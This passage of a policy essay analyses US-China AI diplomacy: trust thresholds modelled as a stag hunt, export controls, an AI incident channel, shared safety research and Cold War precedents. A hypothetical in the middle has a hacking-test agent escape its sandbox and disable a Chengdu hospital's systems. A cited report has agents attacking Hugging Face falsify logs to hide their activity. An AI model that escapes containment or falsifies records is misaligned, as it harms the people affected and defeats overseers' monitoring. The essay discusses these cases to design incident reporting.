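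The stag hunt described earlier makes it possible to see how much this matters. There, restraint was worth 4*p* and racing 2 + *p*, where *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, and the trust threshold was 67 per cent. Suppose that controls reduce the value of a mutual pause to China, because it would be accepting inferiority. If the value falls from 4 to *a*, restraint is better when *ap* > 2 + *p*, which means

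*p* > 2 / (*a* − 1)

If *a* is 3.5, the threshold rises to 80 per cent, and if it is 3, no level of trust is high enough. But controls can also make racing less attractive, because a country without chips is less likely to win. If *a* is 3 and controls also lower each of China's payoffs from racing by one point, restraint is better when 3*p* > 1 + *p*, so the threshold falls to 50 per cent.

| Effect of controls on China | Value of a mutual pause | Value of racing alone / both racing | Trust threshold |
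|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 / 2 | 67% |
| A pause looks slightly worse | 3.5 | 3 / 2 | 80% |
| A pause looks much worse | 3 | 3 / 2 | None is high enough |
| A pause looks much worse, and so does racing | 3 | 2 / 1 | 50% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the gamble behind controls. Supporters need China to conclude that it can't win, not merely that a deal would be humiliating. According to VOA, McGuire thinks China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. He thinks the relationship may not support much more than the modest results of the September summit, though he values talks as a way for each government to understand the risks. If he is right, the current controls give China a reason to resent a pause without persuading it that racing is hopeless.

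Anthropic would respond by tightening the controls until the lead is beyond doubt, but that could provoke the kind of attack Katzke and Futerman feared. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, but people who think China wants to dominate will not accept that the dilemma exists.

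### When conduct would be good enough

Asking for good conduct is more practical than asking for trust, since officials can observe what a country does. But this demand can become just as circular. Refusing to discuss safety counts as bad conduct, but if Beijing agrees to talk, critics may call that a performance meant to get the controls lifted. Chinese companies that can't buy chips legally have more reason to smuggle them, and the smuggling then becomes an argument for the controls. Without agreements, China also has few chances to show that it keeps them.

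Washington could break this circle by naming in advance the conduct it wants and what China would get in return. It might ask that all ten leading Chinese developers publish safety tests, and that Beijing prosecute companies that sell fraudulent access to American models and report serious accidents through the new incident channel. If Washington would never offer chips in return, it should admit that the controls don't depend on Chinese conduct. Someone who opposes chip sales because they help China's army would still oppose them if every Chinese laboratory published perfect safety tests.

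## The case for limited cooperation without trust

A number of American and Chinese authors think the two countries can cooperate without waiting for China to behave better or for Washington to trust Beijing. Some dangers threaten both countries, and each would gain by reducing them whatever it thinks of the other.

In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI*, Hass and Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, discuss how terrorists and criminals might use AI to attack infrastructure or develop biological weapons. Chan says the United States and China can reduce this danger without "broad trust, strategic alignment, or compromise on national interests", and would begin with nonbinding guidelines. Castro (2025), in *China US can compete and cooperate on AI*, adds that the two countries don't need similar laws either. He compares joint safety testing and incident reporting to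 American and Soviet collaboration on nuclear safety.

CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also wants to manage risks separately from the wider competition. It suggests exercises in which experts work through an AI failure that one side might misread. It hopes that such steps will "rebuild a minimal level of trust", whereas Chan treats trust as unnecessary for cooperation.

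### How much trust a warning needs

In the stag hunt described earlier, a state that held back while its rival raced got 0, compared with 2 if both raced, so it needed to be 67 per cent sure that its rival would also hold back. A state risks much less by warning a rival about an escaped AI agent. If the rival never returns the favour, the state has lost some secrecy and suffered some embarrassment.

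Suppose that cooperating alone is therefore worth 1.9 instead of 0, and the other payoffs stay the same. If *p* is the probability that the rival cooperates too, cooperation is better when

4*p* + 1.9(1 − *p*) > 2 + *p*

which means when *p* is greater than 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If cooperating alone is worth more than 2, a government should do it even if it is certain that its rival won't.

In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, argues that the United States and China should publish their research on keeping AI under control. It thinks the United States might benefit even if China published nothing, because Chinese companies could use the American research to make their own models safer.

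Chan is right that some agreements need very little trust when they require little of either side, but governments don't always see such agreements that way. China-US Focus argues that shared worries have rarely led to practical cooperation because each government first asks whether a proposal would help the other side. The statement on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi made in 2024 required little of either country, yet Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that it took more than a year to negotiate. He blames Chinese scepticism of American proposals and Beijing's reluctance to differ publicly from Russia, which had opposed similar language elsewhere.

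Governments may also disagree about which dangers are serious. In *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism"), Qi Haotian (2025) of Peking University sorts countries' relations on AI by how large a risk is and how easy it is to identify. Qi warns that states that rate the same risk differently will differ in their willingness to cooperate.

### What to discuss first

The most cautious plan is in MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), which Brookings published before the talks began. They want the two governments to exchange technical knowledge without bargaining over it. Each side would explain how it tests models and what safeguards it uses, and neither would make its precautions depend on the other's. They call this arrangement "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment.

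Their short list of topics covers cyber-attacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors such as defective code that could do catastrophic harm to infrastructure. It leaves out export controls and Chinese access to the best American models. They also oppose using the talks to press China to stop releasing models that anyone can download, although they would discuss how to make those models more secure. This avoids the most divisive subjects but leaves a gap, because both governments want to keep dangerous AI away from criminals, and downloaded models are the easiest kind for criminals to use.

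MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone red lines (agreed limits on what either side may do) until confidence-building has restored "a minimum level of trust". Two American specialists would move faster. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, wants the governments to define red lines on issues such as AI-enabled hacking and military escalation. Chris McGuire, who supports strict export controls, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development somewhat and America's modestly. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both goals too ambitious for now. But they don't explain how anyone would recognise when trust had reached this minimum level, so either government could put off red lines indefinitely.

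The Center for American Progress proposed that talks with China start with the hardest subject, the possibility that people lose control of the most advanced models. American officials would open with a technical briefing on OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face attack, take questions, and then ask whether China would consider slowing development. The Center also proposed an "AI red phone" for urgent warnings, a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group, a joint commitment to publish safety research, and a statement by the two presidents.

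The phrase "genuine security threat" came from Chinese state television, which had asked Washington to distinguish such threats from mere technological competition. The center expects Beijing to be interested in limited cooperation for selfish reasons. A rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule, and the party probably thinks such a system is more likely to come from a rushing American company than from a Chinese one.

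The center says that talks about slowing down require "mutual self-interest", not mutual trust. That is true of the talks, but an actual slowdown requires much more trust than a crisis hotline does, unless each side can check on the other. Bessent put it more bluntly on 8 September: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

Liu Chong, who works at a think tank tied to China's Ministry of State Security, has a narrower proposal, in which the two governments would agree on terms for risks and on levels of response without showing each other their models' parameters. Common terms would help because Chinese writers use "loss of control" in several senses, as the Center for American Progress notes. The governments could also build on existing work. According to a CISS report from June 2026, the Tsinghua centre and Brookings have held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and security since 2019,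 and each has published three reports on terminology.

The choice of delegates may matter as much as the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander say the official 2024 talks in Geneva drifted into politics and trade because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Sullivan recalls the meeting more favorably, saying it produced no significant results but identified risks that needed more work.

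### How an incident channel would work

Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for AI incidents. Two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Specialists who spoke to VOA described some of the parts it would need.

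The channel depends on domestic reporting, because a government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. Triolo said each country would first need a system that requires its major AI companies to report serious incidents. Companies have reasons not to report incidents, including the risk of lawsuits and lost customers, so a voluntary system would probably miss some of the worst cases.

The governments would then have to agree on when one must notify the other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. Triolo's trigger would give earlier warnings but many more of them, and officials who receive too many trivial alerts may start to ignore them. The first warning might arrive after the damage if the governments reported only serious harm.

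Technical staff would have to run the channel, since a diplomat can't tell a misconfigured test from an attack. They would need to be on duty at all hours and know whom to call at their own country's companies.

They would also need rules about what to leave out of a message. Triolo said that whether the channel survived periods of tension would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Liu's response levels could help. If both governments had agreed that level three meant "an agent is active in your networks and we have not stopped it", an official could report that immediately without describing the model.

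Most incidents could stay with technical staff, but some must reach political leaders quickly. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, included among these the incidents that affect the control of nuclear weapons or similarly critical infrastructure. She also distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, but the affected country may not know which it is facing.

### A hospital in Chengdu

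Imagine that an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills in a closed environment. The agent escapes onto the internet and breaks into the network of a hospital in Chengdu. While searching for files, it disables the system that stores scans and laboratory results. The hospital cancels operations, and Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to servers in Virginia.

An engineer at the company notices unexpected traffic and shuts the agent down. Under a domestic reporting rule, the company tells the American government what it knows within hours. The case meets either version of the threshold because the agent entered a foreign network without permission and did serious harm. American technical staff tell their Chinese counterparts when the break-in happened and which server addresses and accounts the agent used, so the hospital can remove anything the agent left behind.

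The message also says that nobody ordered the attack, which is harder to prove. In an article quoted by The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche observed that it is unclear how either government would assure the other of this. A denial alone is weak evidence, because Washington would also deny a deliberate attack.

Evidence helps only if it would be harder to produce after an attack than after an accident. Suppose Chinese officials initially think there is a 30 per cent chance that the attack was deliberate. Suppose also that the Americans could supply convincing evidence after 90 per cent of real accidents, but could fake it after only 20 per cent of deliberate attacks. If the evidence arrives, the chance of a deliberate attack falls to

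(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 9%

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the channel has to carry evidence that is harder to fake than to supply honestly. If the Americans could fake it just as easily, the figure would stay at 30 per cent.

The company's own logs may not be good enough evidence. VOA cites a Reuters report that the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, so even an honest company could pass on a false record. The Americans could do more to reassure Beijing by revealing the software flaw that the agent had used, because a deliberate attacker would want to keep that flaw for next time. But this is also among the most dangerous information to send, because American hospitals might run the same software, and Chinese hackers could exploit the flaw before anyone repaired it. The staff might solve this by having the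 software's maker prepare a repair first, but that would delay the disclosure while Chinese officials decide how to respond.

The case would not normally need a call between presidents, but it would if patients died, the agent also reached a power grid, or Chinese officials were preparing to retaliate.

The procedure also depends on a company noticing what its agent did. If someone in a third country downloaded a Chinese model and used it to attack a hospital in Ohio, the Chinese developer might not know, and Beijing would have no report to pass on. Washington could still use the channel to ask about the attack, but Beijing might truthfully answer that it didn't know.

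### Research that rivals can share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined which safety research countries such as the United States and China could share at the least risk. The 22 authors chose four areas in which international cooperation had begun or had prominent supporters:

- Verification: ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used to train it.
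- Protocols: written procedures and standards, including a common definition of an AI incident.
- Infrastructure: shared tools for research, from software to a jointly run computing centre.
- Evaluations: methods for measuring what a model can do and how safe it is.

For each area, they asked whether cooperation would make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give a rival a chance to do harm. Their ratings are judgements, which they support with arguments and examples instead of measurements.

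| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Advantage to a rival | Sensitive information exposed | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

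Protocols came out safest because they mostly write down what everyone already knows. The main danger is political, since countries sometimes push standards that favour their own companies. In verification, a rival that helped to design the checking tools might hide a flaw in them that let it fake compliance. The authors suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find such flaws. (Using these tools to monitor binding limits is a harder problem than inventing them together.)

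Evaluations are riskier because a good test tries to elicit a model's best performance. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers, and developers now build that instruction into some products. A rival that learned a new technique of this kind from a shared test could use it to improve its own models. Tests for weapons also contain expert knowledge about weapons. Shared infrastructure has the broadest range of uses, and a partner could divert a joint computing centre to harmful work.

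No area was rated worse than moderate, which is encouraging, but the ratings do not account for benefits, and the safest kind of cooperation may also be the least useful. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected in the official talks is close to one of the riskier areas. Negotiators could lower the risk by keeping to general procedures. A protocol, such as a rule that companies must check whether a model helps to design pathogens, reveals almost nothing. But a Chinese laboratory with weak tests would most need the evaluation itself, which includes the test questions and the techniques for getting honest answers.

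### Whether a hotline changes the race

People who want trust first can object that none of this slows AI development. A company can report every escaped agent and still build a more powerful one next month. Cold War history supports this objection. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but the Soviet nuclear arsenal kept growing until the 1980s.

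The objection is correct, and supporters of the channel can accept it. A hotline is meant to prevent a war that neither side wants, which is a separate danger from losing control of AI. A government that mistakes an accident for an attack could start a conflict long before anyone builds superintelligence, and the hospital case shows how such a conflict might begin.

Supporters can also hope that the channel will make larger agreements easier. If Beijing received five accurate warnings from Washington over two years, its officials would have some evidence that Washington keeps this kind of promise. That evidence would be modest, because reporting an accident is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead. But an AI channel that nobody answered during a crisis would leave the two governments more suspicious than before. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon,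 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon.

In the two governments' latest agreement, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said on 20 November after the Shenzhen meeting. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a person involved. This covers far more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But "involved" could describe a general who studies a plan for a week or an officer who approves a computer's list of targets in ten seconds. The agreement also leaves companies free to make their models as capable as they can.

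### Whether talks help the other side

Supporters of tight security worry that China will learn from American experts while giving little back. The ratings by Bucknall and colleagues suggest that this risk depends on the subject, and that negotiators can avoid the worst of it by choosing protocols over tests. The risk is harder to avoid with the research that the Center for American Progress wants to publish. The center says that better ways to control AI give no country a lasting competitive advantage, but Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback as a counterexample. This technique, which uses people's ratings to train a model to give the kind of answers they prefer, makes models safer but also makes them perform better. American companies would have to decide case by case whether a technique would improve safety more than it would help a competitor.

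Another worry is that Beijing will prolong talks to buy time, but that can work only if the United States holds something back while they continue. Under MacCarthy and Schonander's plan, the United States holds nothing back, so China gains little by stalling. McGuire agrees that Washington can tighten its controls and cooperate on safety at the same time. The objection applies more to the Center for American Progress. If American companies slowed down while diplomats discussed a joint slowdown, every month of inconclusive talks would help their Chinese competitors.

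Washington has not held back on restrictions so far. It released the rule on remote access three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, but that Xi still called for more coordination against AI risks. The restriction did not stop this meeting, although one meeting can't show how Beijing would treat an agreement that required it to give up more.

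American willingness to talk may depend on who is ahead. Chan told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve discussions with China. If a Chinese company released the world's best model next year, the danger of one side misreading an accident would be at least as great, but an American president might find it much harder to keep the talks going.

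## Whether export controls erode trust and block agreements

People who want to build trust first make two claims about export controls. One is that controls stop the United States and China from agreeing on anything about AI. The other is that controls keep their agreements shallow, so the two governments might share a hotline but would never accept a limit on what they build. The Shenzhen meeting is strong evidence against the first claim, because Trump and Xi discussed AI on the day the new chip rule took effect, but it is much weaker evidence against the second.

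### How controls could lower trust

Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua security centre CISS, blames the distrust on "securitization", the habit of treating a technology as a matter of national security. Xiao (2026) writes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that Chinese and American researchers met at the same conferences for years, until Washington began to describe AI as a race it had to win. Many Chinese now believe that American talk of security hides an intention to contain their country's development. After the November rule, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun likewise accused Washington of using export controls to suppress Chinese high-tech industries, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*.

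How much a control should change a Chinese official's mind depends on whether an American government with no wish to contain China would have imposed it too. Suppose the official thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Washington wants to hold back China's whole economy. A government with that aim would very probably restrict chips for military supercomputers (say 90 per cent), but a government worried only about weapons might well do the same (60 per cent). Once the restriction appears, the official's estimate rises to

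(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%

If the restriction also covers ordinary commercial computing, a government worried only about weapons would be less likely to impose it. If that likelihood is 20 per cent instead of 60, the official's estimate rises to 82 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the breadth of a control can matter more than its existence. The November rule offers mixed evidence. It exempts computing power used only to rank products or videos, but it applies to every company headquartered in China, including those with no connection to the army.

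Export controls can also make safety proposals look like a competitive tactic. Suppose an American official proposes that neither country train a model above a certain size. A Chinese official whose companies can't buy enough chips to reach that size may see only a plan to stop them from catching up. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao warns that talk of a race makes policymakers interpret even precautions as offensive moves.

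Americans sometimes encourage this suspicion. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials valued the safety talks for what they could reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. That may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it makes the talks sound like intelligence gathering. Chinese researchers argue that they need access to a model to assess its safety, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Americans, in turn, can easily take this as pressure for access to sensitive technology.

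Export controls also risk provoking retaliation. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to wider American chip curbs. These materials are used in semiconductors, satellites and military equipment. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites an American government estimate that China produced 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025.

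Beijing has also given retaliation a legal basis. Mondaq's *Caught In The Crossfire* describes the countermeasure laws China has developed since 2020 in response to export controls and sanctions. Under a 2026 decree, the Ministry of Justice can order companies not to comply with foreign measures it considers improper, and companies that disobey risk fines and frozen assets. Another decree forbids some investigations of supply chains inside China. Washington's November rule requires suppliers to learn whether Chinese companies own a data centre's customers. A supplier that made these inquiries in China might therefore break Chinese law, though Beijing has left key terms undefined.

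Frequent changes to the controls damage trust in another way by making American promises look short-lived. In December 2025 the Trump administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. By the end of May 2026 it had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to a congressional committee cited in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). The rule on remote access followed in November. Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* reports that on 29 November the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett promised still tighter controls if officials confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

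A Chinese negotiator would have to ask how long any American concession would last. In VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, Rush Doshi, who handled China policy in the Biden White House, attributes the November rule to the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies the allegation. If Doshi is right, the rule's timing had little to do with anything China did in the AI talks, which would give the negotiator more reason to doubt that a concession would last.

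Chinese policy is not very predictable either. After Washington approved exports of the H200 to China, Beijing in effect blocked its import to encourage companies to use domestic chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. If American officials hoped that selling chips would build goodwill, they got little in return.

### What a lead does to the trust threshold

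All of this could lower Beijing's estimate of the chance that Washington would keep an agreement. Controls also change how high that estimate has to be. In the stag hunt described earlier, mutual restraint was worth 4 to each side, restraint alone 0, racing against a restrained rival 3, and mutual racing 2. If *a*, *s*, *t* and *r* stand for these four values in that order, restraint is better when

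*ap* + *s*(1 − *p*) > *tp* + *r*(1 − *p*)

which means

*p* > (*r* − *s*) / [(*a* − *t*) + (*r* − *s*)]

With the original values, the trust threshold is 2 / (1 + 2), or 2/3.

If export controls give the United States a comfortable lead, they make restraint easier for Washington and harder for Beijing. If the United States holds back while China races, it loses only part of its lead, so restraint alone is worth 1 instead of 0, and its threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 1), or 1/2. For China, as in the earlier example, a pause that freezes it in second place is worth only 3.5, which raises its threshold to 4/5.

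The outcome depends on the initial level of trust. In this table, both governments assign the same probability to the other holding back.

| Each side's estimate | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | Both race | Both race |
| 60% | Both race | Only the United States holds back |
| 70% | Both hold back | Only the United States holds back |
| 85% | Both hold back | Both hold back |

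At 70 per cent trust, export controls turn a joint pause into an American pause that China exploits. That outcome would probably not last. American officials who understood that China now needed 80 per cent confidence to pause would lower their own estimate of Chinese restraint, and if it fell below 50 per cent, they would race too. Controls do not turn a race into a joint pause at any level of trust in this table.

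Supporters of controls can fairly object that the table ignores how a shortage of chips makes racing less attractive. If the shortage lowers both of China's racing payoffs by *d*, its threshold becomes

(2 − *d*) / 2.5

A loss of a third of a point brings the threshold back to 67 per cent, and a loss of half a point lowers it to 60. Controls would then make restraint easier for both countries, as long as they did not also destroy Beijing's belief that Washington would keep its word.

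Some evidence suggests that the loss is real. Hindustan Times cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth. Tencent's president has admitted that training of its Hunyuan models will slow. But the shortage also gives Chinese companies a reason to switch to domestic chips. If those chips improve, *d* will shrink, while the resentment may remain. Controls may therefore help an agreement most in the first year or two after they take effect, and only if Washington proposes one during that time.

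### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Washington and Beijing have discussed AI at five important meetings since 2024, and American chip controls were in force at every one.

| Meeting | Result on AI | American chip policy |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | First official AI talks, no agreement | Controls of 2022 and 2023 in force |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Same controls, which Washington tightened a month later |
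| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to start new AI talks | Approvals for some advanced chips |
| Washington, September 2026 | Incident channel and a regular dialogue | No announced concession on chips |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | By Bessent's account, humans to be involved in military decisions | Rule on remote access took effect the same day |

The Geneva talks best fit the claim that export controls block agreements. According to Singer, the Chinese delegation came hoping to get the controls lifted. The foreign ministry in Beijing later protested American restrictions on China's AI industry, and the talks did not lead to a regular process.

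Six months later, with the controls still in place, Biden and Xi met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over the use of nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes that wording from the White House and reports that the Chinese summary made the same point. The two leaders agreed even though Beijing had long resisted nuclear arms talks. The following month Washington tightened its chip controls and China banned the mineral exports, but neither government withdrew the Lima statement.

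In May 2026, Beijing announced the new AI talks as a formal outcome of the summit. Asia Society observed some weeks later that Washington had issued no parallel statement. Chinese leaders would probably not have been the more eager side if export controls had convinced them that cooperation was pointless. But the timing also fits the view that controls block cooperation, because Washington had spent the previous six months approving large chip sales.

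Negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations before the September summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump and Xi then agreed to set up an incident channel and a dialogue, which the White House expected to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments described the outcome similarly but used different names for the technology. The Chinese foreign ministry announced a "China-US AI Dialogue", The Straits Times reports, while the White House wrote "super intelligence" and, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), maintained that both leaders had agreed to use that term.

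China apparently accepted all this without a concession on chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists the results of the Beijing and Washington summits, including trade and investment bodies, a plan to reduce tariffs and an extension of the trade truce, but the list does not include chips. Beijing may have thought it had an informal assurance, though. When the November rule appeared, China's foreign ministry complained that it "runs counter to the common understanding between the two sides" (Global News, *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*), but did not specify which understanding it meant.

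The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting are harder to reconcile. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the agreement on military decisions Bessent described did not appear in any written statement after the talks. In the Chinese readout, published in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The readout does not mention military AI or chips. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported on 20 November that Washington had not yet published its own account.

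Both versions could be true. Xi may have accepted Bessent's point in conversation while his officials preferred a broader sentence that did not commit the army to anything. China has something to lose from strict wording. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Until the two governments publish the same wording, Shenzhen is weaker evidence of agreement than Lima.

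It is still evidence that Beijing was willing to talk. Bessent is the lead American official on relations with China and helped create the AI dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Chinese officials did not refuse to deal with him even though his department helped write the remote-access rule.

### After the threat of countermeasures

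On 17 November, two days before the Shenzhen meeting, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington insisted on "going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China had suspended its minerals ban in November 2025, and it could carry out the threat simply by letting the suspension expire as scheduled on 27 November 2026.

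Instead, on 24 November the ministry extended the suspension until 27 January 2027. Zhou Mi, a Chinese trade researcher, called this "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Another explanation is that Beijing did not want to endanger its relationship with Trump. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told NDTV that Chinese officials blamed the new curbs on divisions within his administration and saw him as their best hope of stopping more.

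The extension was also modest. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, notes in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that general licensing requirements remain, as does a ban on exports to American military users. The new suspension lasts two months, while the previous one lasted a year. It expires at about the same time as the tariff truce, which ends on 10 January, so the November rule may have had nothing to do with it. Still, each government is now relying on promises that expire within weeks.

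On 25 November Washington also announced plans for new tariffs, including 20 per cent on Chinese goods, and Beijing reserved the right to respond. Trump and Xi still planned to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December. So far the rule has not led either side to cancel a summit or end the minerals truce, although China has not withdrawn its threat. Neither government appears to have announced that the AI dialogue session due by November took place. If it was delayed, the reason could be Chinese anger about chips or ordinary disorganisation.

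### Embargoes and arms control in the Cold War

Western export controls did not prevent arms control agreements with the Soviet Union. From 1949 to 1994, a Western committee called CoCom maintained an embargo on sales of advanced computers, electronics and machine tools to the Soviet bloc. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I agreements, which restricted missile defences and froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. In December 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and allowed each country to inspect the other's missile sites.

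The INF Treaty is a better test than SALT I, because Washington had relaxed parts of the embargo around the time of SALT I. In 1987, by contrast, American politicians were furious that a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba had broken CoCom rules by selling the Soviet Union machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol in protest. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty a few months later. Soviet negotiators had walked out of the same talks in 1983 over the arrival of new American missiles in Europe, not over the embargo.

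The comparison has a serious weakness, however, because the Soviet Union already had enough missiles to destroy the United States despite the embargo. The 1972 freeze left it with more launchers than the Americans, though fewer warheads. Moscow could therefore accept limits without accepting permanent inferiority. American chip controls, by contrast, restrict the main ingredient of the AI systems a treaty would limit. CoCom shows that a government will sign arms agreements with a country that refuses to sell it computers, but not that it would agree to limit its computing power while its rival used an embargo to stay ahead.

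### Public trust and joint research

Public trust also matters, because leaders may hesitate to sign an agreement that their citizens expect the other side to break. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports parallel surveys in the United States and China. Respondents in both countries trusted their own government most on AI governance and the rival government least, with the European Union, technology companies and research institutes in between. People who thought AI was good for society and supported international cooperation had more trust in nearly all of these actors, including the rival government.

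Li suggests that messages about shared benefits might help close the gap. They might, but the survey can't establish that, because people who are trusting by temperament may be more likely to favour cooperation. It also can't isolate the effect of export controls, because people in rival countries would probably distrust each other's governments even without them. Measuring that effect would require comparable surveys from before October 2022.

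Data on joint research suggest that relations were cooling before the chip controls began in October 2022. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found that the number of AI papers with both American and Chinese authors had roughly quadrupled since 2010, but grew by only 2.1 per cent between 2020 and 2021, the slowest rate in that period. The pandemic, visa restrictions and American investigations of scientists with Chinese ties may all have contributed to the slowdown, and the chip controls may later have prolonged it.

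### Officials who cannot follow through

Asia Society instead attributes the talks' limited results to an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to test advanced models often can't make policy and policymakers often can't judge the models.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience testing AI models, but it relies on voluntary agreements with companies and cannot stop a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the center's new head after four days. In June officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing evaluations while they implemented an executive order on AI. The Treasury leads the talks with China, but it has few staff for this work and AI is not its traditional field.

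China has much the same problem. Its internet regulator, industry ministry, security services and army all have some authority over AI. The foreign ministry usually speaks for China on AI but lacks the rank to direct any of them. China's closest counterpart to the American testing centre is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutes that does no testing itself, although several of its members do.

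This explains some things that anger over chips does not. The Geneva talks lapsed after Trump replaced the Biden administration, whose national security and diplomatic staff had run them. Asia Society blames the lack of technical officials with real authority on either side. MacCarthy and Schonander recalled that the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent generalists. Both accounts could be right if diplomats led an American delegation that included experts, but the disagreement shows how hard it is to tell why even one meeting failed.

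Bureaucratic weakness is also partly a choice. Washington wrote a chip rule that distinguishes software that ranks videos from software that writes text, so it could presumably find staff for a hotline if it cared as much about one. Export controls can also make the weakness worse. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has useful expertise in testing, but Washington put it on an export blacklist in 2025, which would make its participation in the talks awkward. A Chinese laboratory that shared its results with the American testing centre would be giving them to the Commerce Department, which decides which Chinese companies can buy chips.

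Asia Society calls the trust deficit fundamental, and argues that fragmented bureaucracies explain why cooperation can fail even when leaders want it. The two explanations are compatible, but the next few months may help show which is better. If technical staff are ready to meet and Beijing cancels because of the chip rule, distrust is the better explanation, whereas bureaucracy is the better one if both governments want to meet but can't agree on whom to send.

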